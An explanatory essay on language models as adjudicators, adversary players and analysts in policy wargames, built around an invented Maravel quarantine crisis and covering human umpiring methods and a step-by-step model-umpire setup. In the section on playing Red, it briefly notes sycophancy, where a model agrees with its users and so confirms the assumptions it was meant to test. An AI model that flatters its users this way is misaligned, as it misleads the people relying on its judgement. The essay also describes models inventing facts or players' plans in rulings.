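# Language models as adjudicators and analysts in strategic wargames

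## What happens in a policy wargame and what a language model can do in it

A wargame is an exercise, without real forces, in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, face the consequences in a model of events, and then decide again. The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* uses a definition from the wargaming scholar Peter Perla, which emphasizes that players' decisions affect the course of events and that events in turn affect what they must decide next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses a similar definition instead of NATO's official one, which leaves out the players' decisions. Wargames can also deal with subjects other than war: health officials have gamed a smallpox attack, and companies game their competitors' moves.

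Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s as training for officers. The policy game, in which players act for governments rather than battalions, originated in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that RAND's mathematicians and social scientists were then arguing over how to understand the effects of nuclear weapons on war and politics.

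Wargames have changed real plans. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a German war against France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, too late to save France. The UK Ministry of Defence says the result led Britain to rework its mobilisation plans. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it helped shift US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

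### One turn of a quarantine game

In an invented crisis, Maravel is a self-governing island that imports nearly all its fuel and holds 30 days' supply. Red, a large mainland state, claims the island. Red's coast guard announces that every merchant ship bound for Maravel must stop for customs inspection, and it stations twelve cutters across the shipping lanes. Red's leaders call this a quarantine, because a blockade would be an act of war. Blue, a distant power that has promised to help Maravel, has two destroyers two days' sail away. Its leaders want the fuel to get through without shooting.

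The organisers give this scenario to everyone and add a page of private instructions for each team. According to Red's page, Red's leaders want talks with Maravel on their own terms and will not fire first. The Blue players never see that page, so this is a "closed" game. In an "open" game, all players have the same information.

Each team sits in its own room, or cell. The Blue team plays a head of government and the main ministers, and the Red team plays the adversary. A third group, called the control team or white cell, runs the game. In some games without a full Red team, the control team supplies the opposition, either by following a script or by improvising events that force Blue to confront a particular decision.

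Each turn covers a fixed period of game time, here three days. The Blue players argue for an hour and then submit a move, the action they want to take, on a sheet that also records their reasons and intended effect. Blue's destroyers will escort two tankers through the line, under orders not to fire first, while its diplomats ask a neutral state to host talks. The Red players submit their move without knowing Blue's. Red's cutters will board any tanker that refuses inspection, and its navy will stay over the horizon.

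The adjudicator, or umpire, now decides what happens when these plans meet. This may be one person, a panel, a rulebook or a computer model. The decision on each move is called a ruling, and it can come from fixed tables and dice (rigid adjudication) or from the umpire's own judgement (free adjudication). Suppose the umpire rules that one tanker docks, while Red's cutters board the other and hold it. The control team then introduces an inject, an event that neither side chose. In this case, insurers withdraw cover from all ships bound for Maravel. Both teams get an update and start the second turn from this new situation.

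After the last turn, the players meet for a debrief and explain their decisions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, treat the debrief as essential to analysis, because the value of a game lies as much in how and why people decided as in what they decided. Blue's defence minister might say, for example, that she would have called off the escort if Red had sent warships instead of the coast guard. The move sheets would not show this, and it could be the most useful thing a real ministry learns that day.

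### Games that teach and games that inform

Some wargames train the people who play them. Others are analytic, meant to help answer a sponsor's question. The U.S. Naval War College runs a regular game to teach strategic planning to senior enlisted sailors. In 2009 it also ran an analytic game to compare ways of organising command, and presented their strengths and weaknesses to the commander of the Pacific Fleet. A game can do some of both, but Francis McHugh, who wrote the College's standard text of 1966, found that designers did better to aim at one purpose. The British handbook repeats this advice.

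What a language model needs to do well depends on whether the game is for teaching or analysis. In a classroom, a quick, plausible umpire may be enough. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a course on China where strict rules and slow adjudication had hindered learning, so a few seminars tried a simpler game with a language model to speed up play. The instructors still decided who won the large battles, and the model wrote the damage assessments. A small error in one of those assessments probably did little harm to the students' learning, but in an analytic game it could end up in the findings.

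### Menus and words

The form of a game's moves matters more than its purpose to anyone who wants to automate it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes "quantitative" games, where players choose from a fixed set of moves and the rules dictate the results, from "qualitative" games, where players describe in words what they would do and anything possible in real life is allowed. The quarantine game is qualitative, because players can make moves that no designer listed in advance, such as "escort two tankers while asking a neutral state to host talks."

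Computers have played menu games for decades. The RAND Strategy Assessment System of the 1980s had artificial players built as expert systems, which are collections of hand-written if-then rules. Later programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing a game repeatedly and receiving a score. Both methods depend on the menu. With a finite list of moves and a rule that gives the result of each, a machine can search ahead or practise on its own for as long as the computing budget allows.

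Open-ended games are harder to automate because a program would have to read a paragraph that nobody had anticipated, work out what would plausibly follow and write that down, without earlier plays of the same scenario to learn from. Hogan and Brennen say this problem was intractable until large language models arrived. They also point out that most early experiments with language models in wargames still had the model choose from a fixed list. One offered 7 types of move, another offered 27, and a third gave the model 21 either-or choices. Results from these experiments may not carry over to a model that writes its own orders.

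The fullest survey of what researchers have tried is by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*. They gathered 100 unclassified studies from 2020 onwards in which some form of AI served as player or adjudicator, and left out single-move games and mere polling of models. Their useful step was to split one scale into two. Older schemes ran from structured to creative games as if players and umpires always had the same latitude. Matlin and colleagues rate the two separately:

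| Players | Adjudicator | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed moves | Fixed rules | Chess, Go, StarCraft | 52 |
| Fixed moves | Free judgement | Drills with set procedures and an expert umpire | 6 |
| Free expression | Fixed rules | Diplomacy with negotiation | 34 |
| Free expression | Free judgement | Seminar games, matrix games, Model United Nations | 8 |

The board game Diplomacy shows why the split is useful. Players can promise and threaten freely, but they choose their orders from a short list, and the rules resolve those orders mechanically. Meta's program Cicero could therefore compete with strong human players without anyone having to automate an umpire's judgement.

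Policy games mostly belong in the bottom row, which has only eight studies. Even that count overstates the relevant work, because two of the studies concern debates between models, one simulates alien civilisations and one is about the oversight of AI systems. The survey stops in 2025, and Matlin and colleagues saw work moving fast towards open-ended play, so the number has surely grown. Still, most of the research on "AI in wargames" until then was about games quite unlike the one a foreign ministry would run.

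### How a language model takes part

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models.

A prompt is the text given to the model. For an umpire in the quarantine game, it would contain the scenario, the two moves and an instruction such as "describe what happens over the next three days". Matlin and colleagues warn that describing the model as a "helpful assistant" or as a "skeptical critic" can change its behaviour significantly, and that someone who wanted a particular outcome could exploit this.

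A prompt can also include a persona, a written description of a character for the model to play. In one exercise by Hogan and Brennen, a "data scientist" persona was more likely to mention training data, and a "lawyer" persona was more likely to mention legal compliance. A persona steers the model towards some of what it learned in training, but doesn't give it private knowledge of how Red's actual coast guard commander thinks.

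By itself, the model retains nothing of the game between requests, so the software around it has to send the record again each time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and it can lose track of earlier events well before it reaches that limit. In a long game the organisers may have to shorten the record, and a promise that Blue made in turn one may be missing by turn six. A closed game also needs a separate record for each team, because otherwise the model playing Red would have Blue's secret orders in its prompt.

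Chance also affects the model's rulings. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Once two runs differ by a single word, the rest of their text can differ greatly. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of ruling that the second tanker gets through, two runs on identical text will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

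Hogan and Brennen regard this as an advantage, since a complicated crisis has no single correct outcome and many runs show a range. They ran one turn of a crisis between two invented countries 20 times with instructions that made both leaders hawks, and armed conflict broke out in 14 runs. When both leaders were doves, it broke out in one. They rightly caution against trusting the raw numbers, which describe how this model responds to this prompt. Nothing in the experiment links 14 in 20 to the odds of a real war.

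### Ruling, playing Red and reading the record

Hogan and Brennen use a list of four basic wargaming tasks: preparing the game, playing it, adjudicating it and interpreting it. Language models can help with preparation, and Panda and Reddie think scenario writing is their most immediate use. Mistakes there also do the least harm, because the staff can correct a draft scenario before anybody plays. The other three tasks are harder, and they match the triangle of player, adjudicator and analyst in the U.S. Naval War College's handbook. The college tells designers to decide which of the three matters most for the game's objectives and to build the game around it without neglecting the other two.

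A model that rules on moves works under time pressure. Between rounds, the control team has to absorb every team's orders and build the next situation from them. Help is very welcome at this stage, but a wrong ruling carries over into later rounds. If the umpire wrongly lets both tankers through, Maravel's fuel shortage eases, Blue's players relax, and Red's players, with their quarantine broken, turn to mines. Every later decision may be sensible, but it responds to a situation that should never have come about. Once play has moved on, the only real way to correct the error is to replay the turn.

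Using a model to play the adversary is attractive because the right people are hard to get. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* that it is difficult to get even an American general to a game for a day, let alone Chinese or Russian nationals with government connections, and proposes simulated players instead. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming in War Games* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes an April 2025 game from a series in which people play alongside or against personas run by Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's software. A poor Red misleads players even when every ruling is sound. If the simulated Red backs down at the first sight of a destroyer, Blue's players will conclude that escorts work, and a Red that is too ready to shoot will mislead them in the other direction. Matlin and colleagues see a particular danger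 in sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are answering, because an agreeable adversary confirms the assumptions it was meant to test.

After the game, the analyst works from the move sheets, notes, transcripts and debrief, which can run to hundreds of pages. A mistake in the analysis doesn't affect the game itself. If a model reports that Blue chose the escort out of concern for its reputation, when the players actually talked about fuel, anyone with the transcript can catch the error and the analysis can be redone. But someone has to check, and the sponsor, who was probably not in the room, reads only the report.

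Giving one model several of these jobs adds further problems. Matlin and colleagues point out that humans lose oversight when AI both plays and adjudicates. The same mistake can also affect more than one job. A model that overestimates how easily a cutter can board a moving tanker would plan Red's move on that assumption and then, as umpire, rule that the boarding succeeds.

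## How human umpires decide the outcome of moves

In the quarantine game, the umpire let one tanker dock and had Red's cutters seize the other. She could have reached that ruling by consulting a table and rolling dice, by judging what Red's captains would do, or by asking everyone in the room. The method determines how much of the game's story comes from the umpire.

### From dice to judgement

The earliest German wargames were variants of chess, in which a unit that lost a fight left the board. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a junior Prussian officer, showed his king a game that was closer to a real battle. Reisswitz's father had invented it, and Reisswitz had rebuilt it with fellow officers in Berlin. The king ordered a set for every regiment. English speakers still call this family of games Kriegsspiel, the German word for wargame.

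Two teams played on a detailed map, in turns that each represented two minutes of fighting. The players gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks on the map as he thought real troops would have understood those orders. He showed only the units that both sides could see, and he could delay a message or let the enemy intercept it. A table set how far troops could move. In one turn, a cavalry squadron could cover 400 paces of open ground, 250 of light forest or 100 uphill. When units fought, the umpire rolled dice to determine the losses, and a damaged unit could keep fighting.

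The tables and dice settled questions that officers could otherwise have argued about, such as whether a battery would stop a charge. A player's rank did not affect the result, and the dice meant that every player had to plan for bad luck. Because no set of tables covered everything, Reisswitz left the remaining decisions to the umpire, who therefore had to be an experienced and impartial officer.

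Later rule-writers added detail for realism, which made the game harder to run. In the 1870s Lieutenant Wilhelm Meckel complained that the rules kept umpires from using their expertise and could never cover everything that happens in a battle. The casualty sums slowed the game down and had little effect on what players decided. Worst of all, few officers were willing to learn the system, at a time when the army needed more umpires. Meckel cut some of the rules but kept the dice and the loss tables. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois dropped those too and let the umpire decide everything.

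This "free" Kriegsspiel was easy to learn and put an experienced officer's knowledge to use, but it removed the part of a ruling that a player could check. Under Verdy's rules, a captain who lost a squadron could no longer look up the table and had only the umpire's word. If a second umpire would have ruled the other way, nobody could show which of them was wrong. Semi-rigid and free umpiring nevertheless became more popular as wargaming spread abroad after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870, as Hanley (2017) recounts in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*.

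### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication today

The U.S. Naval War College still sorts umpiring by how much freedom the umpire has. It compares rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, which the lead adjudicator may change or overrule.

Suppose Red's coast guard cutters try to board a tanker escorted by a Blue destroyer. A rigid umpire looks up "boarding, escorted merchant ship" in a table, finds a 40 per cent chance of success, and rolls dice. A semi-rigid umpire starts from the same 40 per cent, lowers it to 25 because the sea is rough, writes down why, and rolls. A free umpire considers how a coast guard captain would behave when facing a destroyer and rules that the cutters turn away.

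The College also distinguishes open from closed adjudication, based on who takes part in the decision rather than whether the teams share the same information. In closed adjudication the umpires decide among themselves, while in open adjudication both teams are present and the players settle the result in something like a chaired discussion. Open adjudication lets everyone hear the reasons for a ruling, but it is awkward in a game with secret orders because a team can't defend its plan without revealing it.

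The College often uses free adjudication for operational and strategic games because they depend more on expert judgement than on any rule set. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, credits the method with handling situations that no game system predicted and describing success or failure more meaningfully than a count of losses can. However, the method requires a lot of work from the referees and leaves plenty of room for their opinions.

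Fixed rules have biases too, and these can be harder to notice. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes a case in an essay printed with Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), *Wargame Pathologies*. Staff at a large student game were using the RAND Strategy Assessment System to determine outcomes, and Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results. The staff eventually found that the program consistently gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. The rule had been written before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and no later update had changed it.

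A semi-rigid umpire could have overruled the program, but umpires can also use that power to get the answer they want. Yanoschik, who worked in an experimentation branch at Fort Benning, Georgia, proposed a method for deciding when people may reverse a computer simulation's results. Under this method, the staff set the procedure before the event, record every change openly, and never make a change to influence the analysis.

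### Matrix games and estimative probability

In a matrix game, the players do much of the umpire's work. Tom Mouat, a British Army officer who has run such games since 1988, explains the procedure in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020). A player announces an event with a measurable result and gives reasons why it would happen. The other players may give reasons why it would not. If nobody has a good objection, the action normally succeeds at once, because the aim is to build a believable story and keep it moving.

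When there are good reasons on both sides, an umpire can decide, the group can talk until it agrees, or an expert can rule on a technical point such as whether a cyber attack is feasible. Hobby players usually roll two six-sided dice and need 7 or more, adding one for each good reason in favour and subtracting one for each good reason against. With no reasons either way, the chance of success is 21 in 36, or 58 per cent. One unanswered objection cuts it to 42 per cent, and one unanswered supporting reason raises it to 72. Each accepted reason therefore changes the chance of success by about 15 percentage points, however weak the reason is, so Mouat has the facilitator count a compelling reason double and group weak ones together.

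For professional games, Mouat usually prefers estimative probability, in which the participants estimate the odds themselves. Suppose Blue's players argue that a neutral state offers to inspect the second tanker in its own port and that Red, satisfied, lets the ship go. They say Red's leaders want talks and could present the inspection as a success for Red's customs rules. Red's players object that accepting foreign inspectors would weaken Red's claim to authority over Maravel.

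Five people now step out of their roles. Each privately writes down a chance of success, and they all reveal their numbers at the same time: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 per cent. The median, or middle number, is 50. The mean is 54 because the 90 pulls it up. If that rater had written 60 instead, the mean would have dropped to 48 and the median would have stayed at 50. The facilitator takes the median and rolls percentage dice, and the tanker goes free on a roll of 50 or less. The choice of average can change the outcome, since a roll of 51 to 54 would free the tanker under the mean but leave it in Red's hands under the median.

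Mouat's 2020 guide allows the mean but prefers the mode (the most common answer) because it is quicker to find. Here all five numbers differ, so there is no mode. Mouat later recommended the median for groups of fewer than about twenty, to limit the pull of extreme answers (summarised in Epstein 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). He also wants the spread recorded. The ruling would have been the same if all five people had written 50, but a sponsor should be told that informed people put Red's chance of accepting the offer anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. The facilitator should also ask the person who wrote 90 to explain her answer, which may be wrong or may reflect experience that no one else in the room has, such as negotiating with Red's customs service.

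The participants use numbers because people interpret words for probability differently. The teaching slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025) observe that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance. Printed cards for the purpose, such as The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1*, pair each number with a phrase. That deck labels 50 per cent "probable", a word many people would use for a higher chance.

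To support polling the room, Mouat cites forecasting research in which groups often beat individuals. He notes that members need different knowledge and must judge independently, and that too much discussion too early makes a group worse. Wargames often don't meet these conditions. Players who have just argued for an action find it hard to rate it impartially, and officers from the same service may have learned the same error on the same course. *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that probability cards can reinforce group-think. Secret voting stops people from copying each other's numbers but doesn't correct an assumption they already share, which will produce a narrow spread of estimates that looks like confidence.

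Dstl often uses matrix games and values them for teaching and for mapping out a problem. When it used them for analysis, it found that umpires making rapid decisions judged similar actions differently, sometimes within one game, and that poor records made it hard to tell afterwards why things had happened. In 2021 it started work on an alternative called *Contested*, which it describes as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives each action's chance of success and possible effects. Dstl reasonably says this removes the risk of bias in rulings made on the spot. The judgement now lies with the people who wrote the booklet, and Dstl acknowledges that they designed the outcomes to steer play towards certain situations. But outsiders can read the booklet, dispute it and change it before anybody plays.

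### The umpire as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013) argued in *Adjudication* that umpires are the "dominant players" in games that explore unfamiliar strategic problems. He excluded games that teach officers about well-understood problems.

The conference paper *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011) sets out the steps an umpire follows. In a game about ordinary battlefield attrition, physics and the record of past small-unit actions give the umpire a range of possible results, and the umpire chooses one or rolls dice for it. No such record exists for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so the umpire has to decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then how much to tell each team, while knowing no more about such wars than the players do. Downes-Martin asks why the umpire's expert advisers aren't playing if they really know more.

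In the Maravel game, an umpire who believes that blockading states back down under pressure will rule that the escorted tanker gets through, and the sponsor will read that escorts work. That finding comes from the umpire's belief, which no one in the game examined.

Downes-Martin also objected to treating the players' decisions as a game's main result. He cited psychological research in which people could not reliably say how they would have behaved with different information. A minister's choice in an invented crisis is therefore poor evidence of what she would do in a real one. Beliefs tend to survive contrary evidence, so he proposed studying them by asking why players acted or held back, what message they meant to send, and what message the other side received. Analysts should ask the umpires the same questions.

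The claim about umpires' power mostly follows from a description of the job, because whoever decides what happens and who hears about it shapes everything the players respond to. That description doesn't show how much a particular umpire shapes a particular game, which one could test by giving the same moves to different umpires and comparing the results. Downes-Martin reports no such comparison, but Epstein has since run one with language models as the umpires. An umpire's power should also vary with the method, since a rulebook shifts much of it to the people who wrote the rules and a vote shares it among the raters.

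Downes-Martin's evidence that umpires are overconfident is weaker. He relies on a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, in which people in the bottom quarter on a test rated themselves well above average. Those people were bad at the tasks tested, such as logic and grammar. Downes-Martin extends the finding to experts by arguing that everyone is "by definition" unskilled at a novel problem. But a retired ambassador who has never seen a quarantine of Maravel has still seen many governments look for a way out of a confrontation. Some of that experience will carry over and some will mislead her, and the study didn't measure how much.

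There is evidence against the argument about decisions. Mouat cites research by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong in which role-playing predicted decisions in conflicts better than unaided experts did. Mouat attributes this to the way a conflict unfolds through action and reaction, which players work through and a lone expert has to imagine. A method can outperform unaided experts and still be wrong much of the time, but it is too strong to say that decisions in a game have no predictive value.

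The proposed replacement has its own problem, because if people don't know why they act as they do, the reasons they give in a debrief are also doubtful. Blue's defence minister, who says she would have called off the escort if Red had sent warships, is making the kind of prediction that the research found people make badly. Downes-Martin accepts that people's statements about their beliefs are unreliable, so the analyst has to infer beliefs partly from decisions. He presents the predictive value of beliefs as a hypothesis, and his main example, a 2009 nuclear game, does not test it. The staff compared the messages players meant to send with those their opponents received, but did not analyse the umpires. A decision and the reason given for it are each best treated as weak evidence on its own, and a report containing only the decisions leaves out half the evidence.

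### How rulings go wrong, and what umpires do about it

In 2004 Weuve and colleagues, from the research organisation CNA and the Naval War College, catalogued the ways professional wargames fail. They drew on their own experience and game design theory, and they don't call their approach scientific. The catalogue is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often each failure happens.

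One failure they describe is the "hand wave", in which an umpire allows something without checking that it is possible. Rubel's example is a Marine brigade that joins up with its stored equipment at sea, which nobody had shown could be done. A hand wave can be legitimate in a game about future forces if somebody writes the assumption down. Otherwise, the assumption appears to be a finding in the final report, and its senior readers are unlikely to notice the mistake.

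Other failures come from haste. An umpire tells Blue's commander what share of his force he has lost, but has no time to explain why, or may not quite know. The commander has to guess why the plan failed and bases the next decision on that guess. Rubel rejects the usual excuse that this imitates the fog of war, because the confusion comes from the way the staff ran the game. Directors short of time also skip ahead by days or weeks, and so assume many decisions that the players never made. Rubel says the game then becomes a sort of story told by the umpires.

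Rank can distort rulings too. Mouat's slides list "Senior Officer Present" among the methods of adjudication. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes problems caused by the designer's boss, the players and the sponsor. In matrix games, Dstl has seen the most senior or most expert voice drown out the others.

According to Epstein's summary, a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, an American professional body, listed reliance on one adjudication technique, or a small fixed set, among the barriers to a valid and useful wargame. The group described the worst case as a game that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". An obviously bad game does less harm because nobody acts on it.

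Most of the remedies cost little money but take a lot of time. Rubel wants game directors to insist that umpires write down the main assumptions behind each ruling, so that analysts can trace an event back and decide whether to trust it. The British defence ministry's *Influence Wargaming Handbook*, which Epstein also summarises, recommends giving a reason and a statement of confidence with each outcome, having somebody attack the rulings as an opponent would, and comparing several techniques to see where they agree. It also suggests rotating the umpires.

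These measures can work against one another. Rotating umpires keeps one person's convictions from shaping the whole game, but a new umpire may judge turn four by a different standard from turn three. A panel reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it is slower and doesn't correct errors its members share. Writing down reasons takes time, and the rulings were opaque because umpires had too little of it. Reviewing the rulings after the game can show that a conclusion depends on one doubtful boarding, but by then the players have already played three turns based on its result.

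The handbooks base these remedies on professional experience. Epstein, who favours them, describes much of the field's practice as rules of thumb that practitioners still argue over. I think the written reasons are the most important remedy, because the other checks rely on them.

### What makes a good adjudicator

Under the German armed forces' wargaming handbook, as Epstein summarizes it, rulings should be quick, consistent and transparently communicated so that players keep their confidence in the game. These criteria are a fair start, but a biased umpire could meet all three. The failures above suggest further criteria, which apply whether the umpire is a person, a panel, a rulebook or a program.

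| Quality | Question | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could this result happen, given the forces, the distances and the politics? | Experts who did not play review the ruling and its assumptions |
| Consistency | Do similar moves get similar rulings? | The adjudicator rules again on old moves without seeing the first answers |
| Impartiality | Does it matter who made the move, or how well they argued? | Staff swap the teams' names, or reword the move and keep its substance |
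| Range | Can the adjudicator handle a move that nobody planned for? | Testers submit some before the game |
| Explanation | Can an analyst trace the result to stated reasons? | Someone outside the control team reconstructs a turn from the log |
| Honesty about doubt | Do the stated odds mean anything? | Analysts compare them with real outcomes in past cases, where those exist |
| Discretion | Does each team learn only what it would really know? | Staff compare the updates with the other team's secret orders |
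| Speed | Do rulings arrive in time for the next turn? | Staff time them in a rehearsal |

No adjudicator will do well on every criterion. A rulebook gives consistent rulings but covers a limited range of situations, while an experienced officer can often handle a wider range but rules less consistently. Which criteria matter most depends on whether the game is meant to teach or to inform. Meeting them all would still not show that a ruling about an unprecedented crisis is correct, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

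Some of these tests are also hard to run on people. An officer asked to rule twice on the same boarding remembers the first answer and will probably stick to it, and few officers would agree to repeat the ruling fifty times. A language model that receives only the scenario and the move has no memory of its earlier ruling, so repeating the test requires little more than computing time.

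## Setting up a language model as umpire

The quickest way to use a language model as an umpire is to give it the scenario and both teams' moves and ask what happens next. The answer takes seconds and usually reads well, but the control team can't tell from it what odds the model gave Blue, whether the model accounted for Maravel's fuel stocks, or which details it made up. A more careful set-up breaks the ruling into parts and gives the model only the parts that need judgement. Most of the steps come from the exercise software that Epstein used to compare adjudication methods, and the human check comes from classroom games.

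### One move from start to finish

It is the second turn of the Maravel game. One tanker has docked, Red holds the other, and insurers have withdrawn cover. Blue's players submit a new move in which their treasury will insure any ship bound for Maravel and the two destroyers will escort three more tankers through the line. They want all three to dock within three days and put the chance of this at 60 per cent. Red's players have secretly ordered their cutters to block the tankers' path this time, but not to board them.

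The control team chose semi-rigid adjudication before the game and starts from Epstein's rules. Epstein advises choosing the method of adjudication before the model, because the same model contradicted itself far more often under free adjudication than under semi-rigid. A stated chance of 60 per cent becomes a target of 9 or more on a twenty-sided die. Each argument for or against success shifts the roll by one, as in hobby matrix games, up to a net change of three in this game. Blue's players argue that state insurance solves the shipowners' problem and that Red let an escorted tanker through last turn. The control team objects that two destroyers can't stay beside three ships. The net change is plus one, so a roll of 8 or more will succeed, a 65 per cent chance.

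These rules reward a team for overstating its chances by giving it an easier target. Epstein notes that rigid adjudication, in the Naval War College's sense, uses tables built from data that don't depend on the player's claim. An analytic game should use such a table wherever one exists.

The next decision is what information to give the model. Epstein's models received the scenario, the move with its arguments and established facts, each side's resources, and their own earlier rulings in that game, which is much less than a human umpire would know. Earlier rulings help the model follow precedent, but they also carry early mistakes forward. In the Maravel game, the model also needs Red's secret orders because the result depends on both sides' plans. The team therefore uses a separate request to write Blue's update and leaves Red's orders out of it, so that the model can't leak them.

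The instructions then list the factors the ruling should rest on: distances, numbers of ships, standing orders and each government's aims. They let the model move the rulebook's modifier by up to two points in either direction, which is ten percentage points on this die, and require a reason for each change. They also specify the reply's format. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling describe a German armed forces prototype from 2024 in which the model's replies sometimes had the wrong structure and the software had to catch the errors. The prototype used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models keep to a format more reliably, but the software should still reject a ruling that lacks a number. The instructions can also allow "not sure" as an answer, but Epstein's panel of four models had that option in 1,511 rulings and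 never used it, so the staff can't count on the model to identify the hard cases.

Forces and promises go into a ledger, which can be an ordinary spreadsheet. It shows that Maravel has 29 days of fuel: the original 30, minus three days' use, plus two days' worth from the tanker that docked. It also lists Red's twelve cutters, two of them guarding the seized tanker, and Blue's two destroyers, which have orders not to fire first. The model can read the ledger but can't change it. If Blue's players tried to send a third destroyer, the staff would refuse the order before the model saw it. Epstein recommends that people or software, rather than the model, handle everything they can check mechanically, and wants the final report to state how much of the result the model decided.

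A table of speeds and distances shows that the convoy can reach Maravel in three days. The rest is a matter of judgement, and the model proposes changing the modifier from plus one to minus one, arguing that Red also seized an escorted tanker last turn, so that turn is not evidence in Blue's favour, and that ten cutters can get in the way of three ships more easily than two destroyers can clear a path. Blue now needs a 10 or higher, a 55 per cent chance.

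The lead umpire reads the draft before anyone rolls. The draft mentions a Blue supply ship that isn't in the ledger, so she deletes the sentence, checks that neither reason depends on it, and approves the odds. If she waited until after the roll, she could find a reason to change any result she disliked.

The die roll is 9, and the convoy turns back. Maravel has 26 days of fuel left. Blue learns from its update that cutters blocked the tankers' path, but not that Red's captains had orders not to board any ship. Weller and colleagues had their model write such updates in the role of a journalist in the conflict region, so the player might read about a power cut and have to guess who caused it.

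Finally, the staff save the moves, the ledger, the exact text they sent to the model, its version and settings, its reply, the umpire's edits and the roll. Epstein did not record the model versions or settings in his experiment, and says an exact rerun may not be possible. In this game, an analyst can see from the log that the 9 would have succeeded under the rulebook alone. Blue failed only because of the model's two-point adjustment, and the analyst should say so before telling a sponsor that convoys don't work. People can use the logged reasons to challenge the adjustment, although those reasons don't prove how the model arrived at it.

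### Snow Globe

Snow Globe, the open-source program that Hogan and Brennen released in 2024, does much less to separate these parts. It has three kinds of agent. The control agent moderates the game, player agents choose actions, and team agents represent groups of players. A team agent collects a plan from each member and then has a designated leader merge the plans into one.

The program stores the game as a "history", an ordered list of text entries that each belong to an agent. All players can share one history, or each can have an incomplete version, which makes a closed game possible. On each turn, a player agent's model receives the history, the agent's persona and a question about what the agent will do. The control agent then sends all the plans to its model with the instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the period the turn covers, such as the next month.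 Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to that instruction was enough to produce events that no leader had ordered, such as civil unrest.

Their published example shows the limits of asking for a narrative. Azuristan and Crimsonia, both with peace-loving leaders, are in dispute over Tyriana, a breakaway province of Azuristan. Azuristan's president opens talks, reinforces the border and offers Tyriana investment and tax breaks. The ruling restates most of both leaders' plans as things they did, and adds that several Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan and that ethnic tension flares up elsewhere. It never mentions the investment offer, so a player wouldn't learn whether money could keep the province. A 2026 model would probably write a fuller account, but the instruction still doesn't require the model to say which actions succeeded.

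Hogan and Brennen report that the weaker rulings often repeated the previous turn's text or invented plans the players had never made. They still defend invention in general, because a model that could not make things up could not write a plausible ruling. Their defense is fair when the model invents a riot, since supplying outside events is part of an umpire's job. Inventing a player's plan is worse, because it takes a decision away from the player, and the game exists to study players' decisions.

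People can replace the model in any role, including control. A web page shows them the prompt the model would have received, and they type the answer. The program also works with a small model running on a gaming laptop, which suits organisations that can't send their scenarios to an outside company.

A later version of IQT Labs' *Snow Globe*, described on its project page, put the scenario, goals, players and advisers into one file that organisers could edit without programming. Human players could have advisers run by the model. One sample scenario is based on the 1981 stranding of a Soviet submarine near a Swedish naval base. It invents names for the two countries but keeps the real names of the base and of Sweden's politicians, so a model could easily recognise the episode and recall how it ended. Organisers who adapt historical events need to disguise them more thoroughly. The CIA's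 games with simulated personas also ran on Snow Globe. IQT Labs archived the code in March 2026, so people can still copy it, but IQT Labs no longer updates it.

### The Pacific Strategy game

The US Army War College gave its model a smaller role. In September 2025, War Room published an account by college staff members Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield. Their students spent three days wargaming a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covered a six-month crisis, the second covered two months that included the invasion, and the third covered 72 hours of fighting.

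Each turn ended with a half-hour briefing from the students, a map, and a written plan, usually 5 to 10 pages long. The instructors discussed the main results among themselves and uploaded both teams' plans to the model. The model already had the course material, the scenario book and each team's private instructions, and the instructors told it to prefer these to the internet. It identified the points where the plans collided, recommended an outcome, and drafted a timeline and an intelligence report. The instructors decided the outcomes of large battles themselves. One instructor briefed the students on the main results immediately, and the detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later.

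The model sometimes invented facts, which the instructors had to correct. The instructors also changed some outcomes on purpose, for instance to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. This makes sense in a classroom, but in an analytic game it would put the staff's own decision into the findings unless they recorded it as an inject.

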